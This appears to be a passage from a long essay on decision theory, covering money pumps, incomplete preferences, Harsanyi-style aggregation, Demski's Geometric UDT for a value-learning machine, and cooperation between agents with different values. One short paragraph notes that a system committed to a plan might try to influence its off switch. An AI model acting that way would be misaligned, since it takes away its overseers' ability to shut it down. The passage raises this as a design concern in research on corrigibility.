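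Money-pump arguments fill this gap with assumptions such as separability, and the arguments depend on one another. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs both assume completeness. If an agent can avoid the money pump for completeness, neither argument applies to it. The coin pump is an exception because it supports a weaker version of independence and assumes neither completeness nor transitivity.

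Gustafsson says he has only "almost" a money-pump argument for continuity. A person who won't accept the slightest extra risk to her life for any amount of money violates continuity. She would pay a fixed sum to remove such a risk, however tiny. She gets a lower risk for her money, though the price looks extravagant. Gustafsson mentions a rule of this type that puts avoiding the worst outcomes first and satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. Nobody can pump its followers for a sure loss, even if they aren't resolute. So even an agent who updates in the ordinary way can be safe from such losses without having a real-valued utility function.

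### Do unranked options stay unranked?

Some theorists think that an agent with incomplete preferences will end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Suppose a committee of two has an even chance of starting with A or with B. If it starts with A, someone will offer B in exchange, and if it starts with B, someone will offer A+. Both members prefer A+ to A, but one ranks B below A and the other ranks B above A+. Each vetoes one of the swaps, so the committee always keeps what it has.

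Both members would gain by promising in advance not to use their vetoes. The committee would then get B half the time, as before, and A+ instead of A the other half. If one offer were more common than the other, a member could make her promise depend on a random draw to keep the chance of B the same. Once they have promised, they act on a complete ranking, with A+ above B and B above A.

The same argument applies to a single agent with these incomplete preferences who chooses her policy in advance.

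| Policy | Starts with A | Starts with B | Complete ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | A | B | none |
| Always swap | B | A+ | A+, B, A |
| Swap only B for A+ | A | A+ | A+, A, B |
| Swap only A for B | B | B | B, A+, A |

Never swapping is worse than always swapping, because it replaces a half chance of A+ with a half chance of A. The agent can't rank the other three policies against one another, and each is what some agent with a complete ranking of the outcomes would choose.

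Defenders of incomplete preferences answer that this pressure affects only agents who don't look ahead. An agent who knows which offers are coming can plan around them, and one who doesn't know won't notice what she has missed. Critics reply that real agents are usually in between, with some idea of which offers are likely. It is then tempting to say that she should reject a gamble if another is sometimes better and never worse. But when some results are unranked, that principle leads in a circle. Suppose three gambles depend on the roll of a die:

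| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B | A |
| Y | A | A+ | B |
| Z | B | A | A+ |

X gives a better outcome than Y on a roll of 1 or 2 and never gives a worse one. The same is true of Y compared with Z on a 3 or 4, and of Z compared with X on a 5 or 6. Yet all three gambles give the same one-third chances of A+, A and B.

One proposal lets the agent adopt any plan that no available plan beats, but requires her to keep to it. Under this rule, her later choices provably never reduce the set of plans she was free to adopt, as long as she knew about all the options. If options she hadn't thought of turn up, the set can shrink, but only within limits. Critics object that this merely moves the problem to the first step, because once she picks a plan, she behaves as though she had complete preferences.

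The reply is that following one plan once doesn't show that she has a complete ranking. She might choose B over A+ today, and in a separate problem choose A+ when B and an improved version, B+, are also available. No complete ranking allows both choices, because B would have to be at least as good as A+, and A+ at least as good as B+, which would make B at least as good as its improved version.

The critics' charge has more force against an updateless agent, though, because she chooses one policy for both problems. If her prior gives each problem probability ½, the inconsistent pattern yields B or A+ with equal chances. She could instead take A+ in the first problem and B+ in the second, which yields A+ or B+ with equal chances and is clearly better. An agent who compares whole policies as gambles must therefore reject the inconsistent pattern, although one who treats the problems separately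 can keep it. The updateless agent's values still don't determine which of the remaining policies she follows.

Some AI safety researchers care about this dispute because they hope to build a system with no preference about whether someone presses its off switch, so that it wouldn't give up anything to influence the switch. A system that picked a plan at the start and then defended it might still try to influence the switch. Defenders of the approach therefore add conditions on how the system may choose between unranked plans.

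### Many rules that nobody can pump

An agent with complete preferences can also avoid exploitation while ranking every policy by a rule other than expected utility. Suppose the agent will face one of two choices, with equal probability. One is between (4, 4) and (10, 3), and the other is between (4, 4) and (3, 10).

| First choice | Second choice | Average |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
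| (10, 3) | (4, 4) | (7, 3.5) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 10) | (3.5, 7) |
| (10, 3) | (3, 10) | (6.5, 6.5) |

If she ranks policies by the smaller of their two averages, she follows the last policy in the table. But she would have taken (4, 4) in either case if she had known in advance which choice she would face. No utility function on outcomes gives all three answers, because it would have to rank (4, 4) above both alternatives, and an agent maximizing it would then choose (4, 4) every time. She is still safe from money pumps as long as she keeps to her policy, because no other policy in the table does better on one objective without doing worse on the other.

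An agent who adds the objectives, giving the first ten times as much weight, follows the second policy and can't be money-pumped either. An agent who only discards dominated policies, and has a fixed rule for choosing among the rest, could follow any policy except the first. None of these agents pays for something she could have kept for free, so money pumps give no reason to prefer one of their rules to another. An agent choosing between (7, 3.5) and (6.5, 6.5) has to decide whether an extra half unit of the first objective is worth giving up three units of the second.

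## How can an updateless agent act for several value systems at once?

An agent may have to act for several people who want different things, or she may be unsure which of several accounts of value is right. In either case, she can give each policy a list of scores, one for each person or account. The usual proposal is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Strong arguments support using a weighted sum, but they don't determine the weights. A UDT agent who weights each account of value by its probability in her prior will sometimes ignore conclusive evidence about which values are right, even though those probabilities seem like a natural choice of weights.

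### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published the best-known argument for weighted sums in 1955. Suppose that each member of a society ranks lotteries in a way that obeys the axioms of expected utility, and that society has its own ranking, which obeys them too. Suppose also that society ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does. Then society's utility function must be

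u = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions, no weight θ is negative, and γ is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. If society only has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, some weights can be negative, so that society counts a member's gain as a loss.

The theorem assumes that society maximises expected utility. Someone who shares Diamond's view that it is better to toss a coin for an indivisible benefit will reject that assumption.

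*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends Harsanyi's result to people who can't rank everything. Each person has a set of utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Society also has a set of utility functions, and under a technical condition, each of them is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set.

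For example, suppose Ann values a holiday at 4 compared with staying at home, while Ben values it at anything from −1 to 2. If they have equal weight, the holiday's total value is between 3 and 6, so the couple can prefer it even though Ben can't decide. If Ben has five times Ann's weight, the total is between −1 and 14, and the couple can't decide either. More generally, a society can have complete preferences even if none of its members do, and it can have incomplete preferences even if every member's are complete.

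McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, also drop the continuity axiom. They describe a person who can compare fame and love only roughly, and who cares about money only as a tiebreaker. No real-valued utility function represents her preferences, but a vector of numbers can. Given a further condition on how society treats options that some member can't rank, society's values are still a sum of its members' values, but the values being added are vectors rather than single numbers.

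### What lotteries over policies add

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a society that already has a ranking. Nisan's *A fungibility theorem* (2013) instead considers someone who cares about several things, such as her family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, and has no settled way to trade them off. She can commit today to a policy for the rest of her life, and she can also pick between policies by lottery.

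We can plot each policy as a point, with one coordinate for its expected score on each value. A lottery between two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so the points the agent can reach form a convex shape. If no other policy Pareto-dominates hers, her point is on the outer edge. We can then draw a straight line (or a plane, with three values) through her point that has the whole shape on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights under which her policy is best.

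Suppose the available policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of them dominates another, but no weights make (4, 4) best. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, while the third policy scores 4. If lotteries are allowed, a fair coin toss between the first two policies has expected scores of (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). If the third policy had scored (6, 6), no lottery would have dominated it, and it would have been best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. When Wilson and Marinescu let the oil prospector roll a die, a lottery likewise dominated her third policy.

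(The converse needs every weight to be positive. An agent who gives one party no weight may not care whether she throws away something that only that party wants.)

The argument assumes that each expected score is valuable for its own sake. One commenter on Nisan's post points out that this assumption fails for food and water. A coin toss between 1,000 units of food and 1,000 units of water averages 500 of each, which beats a guaranteed 100 of each, but the person who tosses the coin dies after about a day instead of surviving for a hundred days. Food and water are means to survival, so she should have scored survival instead. The theorem is better suited to complete value systems, which already account for how such things combine.

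### Who chooses the weights?

Dai objected in the comments that a rule for fair compromise may never choose a dominated option and still match no single set of weights. Suppose an agent divides prizes between two parties by maximising the product of their scores. If a prize is worth 10 to either party, the agent gives each of them half, and the scores are (5, 5). This split maximises a weighted sum of the scores only if the parties have equal weight. If a prize is worth 10 to the first party and 30 to the second, the agent again gives each of them half, and the scores are (5, 15). That split maximises a weighted sum only if the first party has three times the weight of the second.

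Nisan replied that if the agent has a prior over the problems she will face, she can treat them as one large problem. Suppose the two prizes are equally likely. Dividing each prize in half gives the two parties an average of (5, 10). If she gives all of the first prize to the first party and all of the second prize to the second party, the average is (5, 15), which is better for the second party and no worse for the first. So an agent who bargains separately over each problem can end up with a dominated policy, which is a good reason to bargain once over the whole policy.

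That answers the objection about consistency, but she still has to choose a point on the edge. She could find a compromise first and then work out which weights support it, but the weights would then only describe a decision she had already made. Nisan agreed that the theorem doesn't supply the weights. He also noted that her beliefs affect which policies look undominated, and that it isn't clear whether she should use her current beliefs or her earlier ones.

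### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider parties who differ in their beliefs as well as their values. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
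|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give it to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry it out. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot splits the cake when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Alice when r is higher, and gives it all to Bob when r is lower, whatever the cake's colour. At r = 2/3 it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, and at r = 1/3 between splitting it and giving it all to Bob, so even then it would never give the whole cake sometimes to Alice and sometimes to Bob.

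Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must evaluate each party's utility by that party's own beliefs. After observing o, it must also multiply each party's original weight by the probability that the party gave to o, so the party who predicted better gains influence.

Suppose one party gives rain a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.1, and the agent weights them equally. Let a be what the agent does if it rains and b what it does if it stays dry. Its score for the whole policy is

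½[0.9 × U₁(a) + 0.1 × U₁(b)] + ½[0.1 × U₂(a) + 0.9 × U₂(b)]

Grouping the terms by weather instead of by party gives

½[0.9 × U₁(a) + 0.1 × U₂(a)] + ½[0.1 × U₁(b) + 0.9 × U₂(b)]

The best response to rain maximises the first bracket, in which the parties' weights are 9 to 1. But both lines are the same sum, so the agent can use equal weights to choose a and b together before it sees the weather. On a rainy day it is still carrying out the policy it chose at the start, though someone who meets it then may think it has started to favour the first party.

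The weights can also be read as probabilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal for two parties when it is best for a single agent who is uncertain about a coin toss that decides whether the first party's beliefs and values are correct or the second's. A UDT agent with a prior over value hypotheses therefore faces the same mathematical problem as an agent with several employers. If all the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

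Danan and colleagues note that economists have proved a society generally can't combine its members' preferences in Harsanyi's way if the members have different beliefs and the society must maximise expected utility using a single set of beliefs. Critch and Russell avoid this difficulty by using each party's own beliefs to calculate that party's expected utility. However, the agreement may then depend on someone's mistaken belief. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the agreement, but by any single forecast of the cake's colour their expected values add up to 30, compared with 40 if they always split the cake. Critch and Russell assume that the two have heard each other's opinions and still disagree, and note that the loser has to keep honouring the agreement after seeing the cake.

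### Puppies or rainbows

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski asks whether an updateless agent can learn what to value. His agent is a superintelligent machine built to serve human values. Its designers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and they think the two equally likely. The machine can find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing.

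We can call the two possibilities rainbow-world and puppy-world. The machine has four policies, and their expected values depend on whether people care only about the world they are in.

| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
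| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, the best policy is to find out what people value and make that. A UDT agent behaves the same way here as an agent that updates.

In the second version, if humans value rainbows, they value rainbows in puppy-world as much as in their own. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, the highest value in the column. A UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even when it has conclusive evidence that people want puppies. Demski credits a colleague who posts as Diffractor with discovering this effect. Hypotheses in which humans value things in other possible worlds are called "nosy neighbors".

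People can care about a world that isn't real as long as something in the real world reflects what would have happened there. Someone might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and people might care about the puppies in it. Demski also mentions people who care about patterns in mathematics, which contains full descriptions of both worlds. Beliefs can have the same effect. Someone who cares only about real puppies has a reason to care what the machine would do in rainbow-world if they believe that Omega creates or destroys puppies here based on it.

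How nosy the values have to be depends on how much rainbows and puppies are worth. Let R be the value of rainbows, P the value of puppies, and k the fraction of full value that a rainbow-lover gives to rainbows in the other world. Always making rainbows is worth ½R(1 + k), while making what people value is worth ½(R + P), so the first is larger when kR > P. With Demski's numbers, k has to be above 0.9. If rainbows were worth 900, k would only have to be above 0.1, and it wouldn't matter whether puppy-lovers were nosy.

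Critch and Russell's theorem explains why the evidence stops mattering. If puppies count only in puppy-world, the puppy hypothesis is like a party who is certain the evidence will point to puppies, so its weight falls to zero when the evidence points to rainbows. If puppies count equally in both worlds, the puppy hypothesis is like a party who assigns probability ½ to each kind of evidence. The rainbow hypothesis assigns the same probabilities, so neither gains weight when the evidence arrives.

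Designers could give nosy hypotheses a prior probability of zero. Demski rejects this because human values may really be nosy.

### Revising the prior without updating

Several writers had already looked for a compromise between updating and never updating. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) discusses agents who haven't thought of every possibility. Suppose Alice is playing chicken against a predictor who swerves if he foresees that she will go straight whatever he does. She plans to go straight regardless. Then the predictor goes straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and never swerve.

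She loses 10 if she crashes and 1 if she swerves. If she gives crazy predictors a prior probability of p, she loses 10p on average by always going straight. If she is willing to swerve, she loses 1, because a normal predictor will foresee it and go straight. So she should be willing to swerve if p is above 0.1. A "closed-minded" updateless agent keeps to her old plan, while an "open-minded" one asks what prior she should have had, given all the possibilities she now knows about, and follows the best policy under that prior.

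She doesn't condition on having seen the predictor go straight. But she can still be exploited, because a normal predictor who knows how she thinks can go straight to make her think of crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues also define a version that can't be exploited this way. They prefer the first version, because the second sometimes requires her to follow a policy she now considers a mistake. They leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values too.

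Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that agents need a revision like this even if they have thought of everything. An agent who will learn about the world needs a broad prior, and a broad prior contains strange possibilities. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance to Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone who would refuse a counterfactual mugging on Earth. As with No-mega, a large enough reward makes a UDT agent on Earth refuse to pay Omega, even after decades of evidence that she isn't in Lizard World. Demski concludes that when people say UDT solves counterfactual mugging, they assume that nothing else in the agent's prior interferes.

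He considers a condition called Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs she had at some earlier point, and that point keeps moving forward. She can still pay in a mugging where Omega uses a recent coin toss, but if Omega comes back every week about the same toss, she eventually stops paying.

A defender of UDT can object that an agent who does this will sometimes regret her own rule and want to change it. Demski answers that nobody has proved that a UDT agent with a broad prior would want to keep its own rule. The defender can also say that UDT gives up value in the actual situation only when the prior supplies a reason. Demski replies that this reason is good only if the prior is. We aren't sure which prior we ought to endorse, and he thinks we should remain able to learn which, just as we would want a machine to learn which of two candidate priors was ours.

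### Bargaining from the updateful policy

Demski's essay suggests that hypotheses could bargain over the policy, but it leaves the details open. John Nash proposed a standard solution to bargaining problems in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal. The parties then choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over that point. If any party would gain nothing, the product is zero, so no party can be left out for the sake of a large gain to another. The parties don't need a common unit of value, since doubling one party's utilities doubles every product and leaves the best option unchanged.

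An example in the essay's footnotes applies this to counterfactual mugging. You have $500, and Omega will ask you for $100 five times, always about the same coin toss. The agent treats heads and tails as two parties and maximises the product of their final wealth.

| Times you pay | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
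| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice is best, whereas an ordinary UDT agent would pay all five times. But this assumes a disagreement point of zero for both parties. Without a deal, you would presumably refuse to pay and keep your $500. If that is the disagreement point, every payment makes tails worse off, so there is nothing to bargain over and you never pay.

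*Geometric UDT* fixes the disagreement point. It is the policy β that an updateful agent would follow. Demski suggests either updateful EDT or Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, using its updated probability, and acts on it. For each value hypothesis i, let Vᵢ(π) be the expected value of policy π if hypothesis i is correct. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

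[V₁(π) − V₁(β)] × [V₂(π) − V₂(β)] × …

One commenter points out that the product of two losses is positive, so the formula could select a policy that is bad under both hypotheses. The agent must therefore consider only policies that do at least as well as β under every hypothesis.

A variant raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability, so that splitting a hypothesis into two identical halves doesn't change the answer. Changing units to make the gains larger multiplies every product by the same amount, so the powers don't favour improbable hypotheses when the gains are below 1, as the same commenter worries they would.

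In Demski's example with nosy neighbors, the updateful policy yields 90 if puppies are right and 100 if rainbows are right. No policy or lottery does better on one hypothesis without doing worse on the other, so there is no beneficial trade to make between them. Geometric UDT therefore keeps the updateful policy, which protects the puppy-lovers.

In the following example, which doesn't come from the literature, a trade is possible. Puppy-world's resources can produce 40 units of puppy value or 600 of rainbow value. Rainbow-world's resources can produce 160 units of puppy value or 300 of rainbow value. Under both hypotheses, people care equally about the two worlds.

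| Policy | If puppies are right | If rainbows are right | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 900 | 450 |
| Make what people value | 40 | 300 | 170 |
| Make what they don't value | 160 | 600 | 380 |

A plain UDT agent always makes rainbows, which yields (0, 900). An updateful agent makes what people value, which yields (40, 300). The last policy yields (160, 600), a gain over the updateful agent of 120 for puppies and 300 for rainbows. The product of these gains is 36,000, and no other policy or lottery has a higher product, so Geometric UDT chooses this policy. Each world specialises in what it is relatively good at producing, as countries do in international trade.

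Plain UDT's choice depends on how many units of rainbow value equal one unit of puppy value. If every puppy score were ten times as large, the last policy would average 1,100 at even odds, compared with 1,000 for always making puppies and 450 for always making rainbows, so plain UDT would choose the last policy. Geometric UDT chooses that policy with either scaling, which is an advantage for someone who can't say how to compare two moral views on one scale.

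Under this trade, if humans value puppies, they live in a universe full of rainbows, and all 160 units of puppy value are in a world that doesn't exist. That is better for them than 40 units at home only if they care as much about unreal puppies as real ones. If the designers wrongly assume this, Geometric UDT gives puppy-lovers nothing, while the updateful policy would have given them 40 units. So an agent should be much surer that values are nosy to make this trade than it needs to be to protect each hypothesis from being ignored.

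### Is making only rainbows a mistake?

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thinks that the plain UDT agent is right. If people don't care which world they are in, the machine has no reason to find out, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. The commenter argues that if this feels wrong, it is because the example leaves out that real people want their values to come out of a good process of reflection. A well-built machine would follow that process instead of averaging over the possible results.

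Demski replies that if "50% puppies, 50% rainbows" describes what people actually want, the machine should make rainbows. But if it means that people have definite values and don't know what they are, always making rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. He says people can know that Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are.

That is true only compared with the updateful policy. In the trading example, someone who really values rainbows gets 600 from Geometric UDT and 900 from plain UDT. Geometric UDT protects puppy-lovers by giving rainbow-lovers less, and the commenter can fairly ask why people who think the two value systems are equally likely should accept this when it lowers their expected value. Demski comes close to conceding this in an earlier draft of his reply, which he includes in the thread. He suggests that Knightian uncertainty about values, as in infra-Bayesianism,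 might justify the protection, but he doesn't develop that argument.

Another commenter proposes that the machine instead aim to match its output to whatever values it observes, regardless of what happens in worlds where it observes something else. The machine would then learn in the ordinary way, but this goal builds in the assumption that human values aren't nosy, which Demski wanted to avoid.

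### One enemy can block every gain

Suppose the designers of the machine in the trading example add a third hypothesis, under which puppies are exactly as bad as they are good under the first. Any policy that changes the total puppy value now does worse under one of these two hypotheses, so the agent has to keep that total at 40.

The agent could still help rainbow-lovers. If it follows the last policy in the table with probability 1/4 and otherwise always makes rainbows, it produces 40 units of puppy value and 825 of rainbow value. That is 525 more rainbow value than the updateful policy produces, with no loss of value under any hypothesis. But the two hypotheses about puppies gain nothing, so the product of the gains is 0 × 0 × 525 = 0. The updateful policy's product is also zero, so the formula doesn't favor the improvement.

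Demski acknowledges the problem and expects it to be fixable. One could leave any hypothesis that can't gain out of the product, while still making sure it doesn't lose. That would allow the extra rainbows, but the agent would still have to give up the trade that raised puppy value to 160, even if the third hypothesis had a probability of one in a billion.

The difficulty is worse when the agent considers a very wide range of values, as Demski expects a system trained by machine learning to do. If every hypothesis about values has an exact opposite, any change that is better under one is worse under its opposite, so no change is a Pareto improvement. He suggests that the policy might have to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true human values. Designers would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out, a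 choice that bargaining was supposed to make unnecessary.

### An honest prior and a fair one

Geometric UDT is consistent with maximising expected utility. It chooses a Pareto-optimal policy, so that policy must have the highest weighted total for some set of weights. In the trading example, (160, 600) is best for any weight on puppies between about 0.65 and 0.94, and the Nash solution corresponds to weights of 5/7 for puppies and 2/7 for rainbows. A plain UDT agent with those weights as its prior would behave the same way.

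Demski calls the original even odds the "honest prior" and the weights produced by the bargaining the "fair prior". Someone could object that this is merely UDT with a different prior. Demski agrees that it is, and sees it as a strength that the agent still counts as rational by UDT's standard.

The fair prior, however, depends on which policies are available, so it isn't a belief about what humans value. Suppose that rainbow-world could produce only 80 units of puppy value instead of 160. Geometric UDT would still choose the last policy, now worth (80, 600), but the fair weight on puppies would rise from 0.71 to 0.88, even though nobody has learned anything about human values. The weight changes because the possible tradeoffs between the two values have changed, so the agent can't know its fair prior until it has compared the available policies. As with Nisan's theorem, the weights describe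 a decision that the agent has reached by other means. For an agent whose values don't come with an exchange rate, how it reaches that decision matters more than the single utility function that fits the result.

### Which facts are moral facts?

Demski extended this idea in his 2026 work on decision problems. The agent sorts possible worlds into groups according to "what we might care about", then chooses a policy such that no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. If all the worlds are in one group, only the average over the prior matters, and the result is ordinary UDT. The more finely the agent sorts worlds, the more it can let what it learns change whose interests it serves. At the limit, where every fact counts as a moral fact, Demski says the agent should update completely.

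On this view, a person can refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without being irrational. She may want money in the real world but not in one where the coin landed differently, so her uncertainty about the coin is part of her uncertainty about what to care about. Heads and tails are then separate groups. Paying gives the heads group $10,000 and costs the tails group $100, while refusing gives both nothing, so neither policy dominates. An agent who cares about both outcomes in proportion to their probability puts them in one group and pays.

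This is a way to describe the selfish, here-and-now preferences that Dai found missing from UDT. Demski says he hasn't worked out the details, and he gives no rule for deciding which facts are moral. Without such a rule, people who disagree about whether to pay Omega can each call their own answer a moral commitment.

Treating every fact as moral does not always lead back to updating, either. In the symmetrical mugging, a policy of paying does better than refusing whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it dominates even for someone who cares only about the side that came up. A CDT agent who updates still refuses.

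## What happens when agents with related algorithms have different values?

The value hypotheses in Geometric UDT all belong to one agent, which can choose a single policy for all of them. Two separate agents have no shared policy, and under FDT it isn't obvious that one agent's choice has any bearing on the other's.

An FDT agent intervenes on a variable named FDT(P, G, x), where her model P includes the value she places on each outcome. Taken literally, this notation means that two agents who use the same method to pursue different goals are computing different functions. That is why the lesion model needed a separate variable for each utility function. The same problem can arise even for the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, since each wants money for herself. Their models match if the prize is "money for me" in both, but not if each model includes the name of the person who gets it.

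### A question that mentions neither forests nor libraries

Suppose Mira values forests and Tom values libraries. Each can give up 1 unit of what they value to create 3 units of what the other values. They can't communicate. The first number in each cell is Mira's result.

| | Tom gives | Tom keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Mira gives | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Mira keeps | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Mira intervenes on a function with her love of forests built into it, Tom's act doesn't change, and she gains 1 by keeping. Tom reasons the same way, so both end up with nothing.

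But suppose both use a general procedure that accepts any goal as an input. Each eventually reduces the problem to the same question: "I can give up 1 of what I value to create 3 of what the other values, and the other can do the same for me. Should I give?" If Mira's graph has a variable for the answer to that question, setting it to "give" changes both acts. She expects 2 from giving and 0 from keeping, so she gives.

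Agents don't need to share values for their decisions to be linked, but their acts must depend on a common step of reasoning, and their different values must not change its result. Yudkowsky and Soares test whether the agents compute the same function, but this test doesn't specify how much detail to include when comparing the functions.

The link can also be partial. If Mira's giving would raise Tom's probability of giving by δ, she gains 3δ in expectation and loses 1, so she should give when δ is above 1/3.

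This example is easy because it is symmetrical. If Tom had to give up 4 units to create 5 for Mira, mutual giving would leave her with 4 and him with −1. They would give under the rule "give if the total goes up" but not under the rule "give if we both gain". A shared procedure therefore has to include a rule for compromise, and the two agents have to arrive at the same one separately.

### Cooperation between strangers who reason alike

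*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies this problem for civilisations too far apart ever to affect one another. The universe may contain many of them. If some of their members reason as we do but want different things, our taking their goals into account is evidence that they take ours into account.

In his model, each agent has a type, which covers both her values and her circumstances. She knows her own type but can only assign probabilities to everyone else's. When there are many agents, her own output hardly matters to her compared with the others' total output. Suppose everyone is like either Mira or Tom, and Mira thinks that a fraction q of the others are like Tom. If everybody gives, each Tom creates 3 units of forest, and each of the other Miras gives up 1. Mira therefore gains if 3q > 1 − q, or q > 1/4.

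Mira may also doubt that the others reason as she does. Treutlein shows that this doubt has the same effect as lowering the probability that those agents exist. If half of the others are like Tom, Mira should give as long as people like Tom are more than a third as likely as people like her to follow her reasoning. Doubt that applies equally to everyone cancels out, but doubt affects her decision if people with other goals are especially likely to think differently.

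The gains from compromise can shrink quickly as agents become more confident that most others share their values. The figures below come from Treutlein's formulas for two equally common types of agents, and compare compromising to each agent pursuing its own goal. "Square-root" and "logarithmic" describe how value grows with the resources spent on a goal. The logarithmic column assumes a billion units of resources.

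| Probability that another agent has the other goal | Gain, square-root | Gain, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

Treutlein assumes the agents follow EDT and start from a common prior about who exists. He believes the analysis also applies to theories like FDT, but doesn't argue for this. A correlation with distant strangers wouldn't be enough for an FDT agent.

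### Everyone has to use the same weights

Harsanyi's theorem gives each cooperator a reason to maximise some weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Treutlein adds that they must all use the *same* weights for the result to be Pareto-optimal. Different weights leave some beneficial trades undone. Suppose Mira stops where she could still create 3 more units of library by giving up 1 of forest, while Tom could swap library for forest at one to one. If Mira makes 1 less forest and 3 more library, and Tom makes 2 less library and 2 more forest, the world gains a unit of each.

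The proof assumes that each agent can adjust her mix of goals smoothly and that the value from different agents adds up. The second assumption excludes anyone who cares about average happiness across the universe. When Mira and Tom can only give or keep, their weights can differ somewhat and both will still give, as long as neither weights their own goal more than three times as heavily as the other's.

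One proposal for choosing the weights is to rescale the utility functions so that they all have the same variance across the possible outcomes, then add them. Treutlein's counterexample can be applied to Mira and Tom. Mira can still give up 1 to create 3 for Tom, but his only alternative to doing nothing lowers his utility by 1 and hers by 3. Their utilities have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, so they get equal weight. The total is highest when Mira gives and Tom does nothing, which leaves her at −1, worse off than with no compromise. Treutlein argues that a rational agent who expects this won't take part, even if she is updateless, because she already expects to lose under her prior.

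Treutlein therefore prefers to choose the compromise first and work out the weights afterwards. He suggests the Nash solution, which never leaves anyone worse off than the disagreement point. It might serve as a focal point, an option that people choose independently because each expects the others to choose it. It is simple, follows from several different sets of plausible axioms, and also emerges from models in which bargainers alternate offers. Treutlein notes that Google Scholar searches return over ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though he admits that this may be partly because Nash's solution came first.

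The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rival to the Nash solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Treutlein objects that this gives too little to agents who share a goal. If three agents divide one unit of surplus and two of them want the same thing, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives their shared goal half, while the Nash solution gives it two thirds.

Agents in the model need not choose the Nash solution. Treutlein uses Spohn's notion of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about everyone's acts under which each agent's act looks best to her, given what it implies about the others' acts. He proves that any compromise at least as good for every type as not cooperating can be such an equilibrium. If the acts are independent, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pursue their own goal. So the agents' beliefs about how their choices are linked determine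 the result. Treutlein concedes that the argument for a focal point rests on a judgement about psychology.

This also complicates the earlier division between forecasting and ranking. To forecast what Tom will do if she gives, Mira has to know how he reasons about her, and he has to know how she reasons about him. Treutlein concludes that such agents can't work out what each act implies before choosing, because they already make choices while working out the implications.

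A subgroup may also prefer its own deal. In one of Treutlein's examples, two of three agents can guarantee each other 5 by leaving out the third, while the Nash solution for all three would give them only about 4.3 each.

### Who settles the terms first?

Updatelessness may not help, because an updateless agent sticks to the policy that was best by her prior, and bargaining can give her a reason to adopt a harsh one. Here is an example that isn't from the literature. Suppose Mira and Tom can give any fraction of their unit. If both give all of it, each gains 2. Mira could instead insist on giving only 0.4, and only if Tom gives everything. If he accepts, she gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 and he gets 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, which is still better for him than no deal. Tom could insist on the same terms in reverse.

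| | Tom yields | Tom insists |
|---|---|---|
| Mira yields | 2, 2 | 0.2, 2.6 |
| Mira insists | 2.6, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of chicken again. If Mira thinks Tom will yield with probability q regardless of what she does, insisting is better for her when q is above 1/4. If each starts out thinking the other will yield with probability 1/2, both insist and get nothing, like the two drivers who crash.

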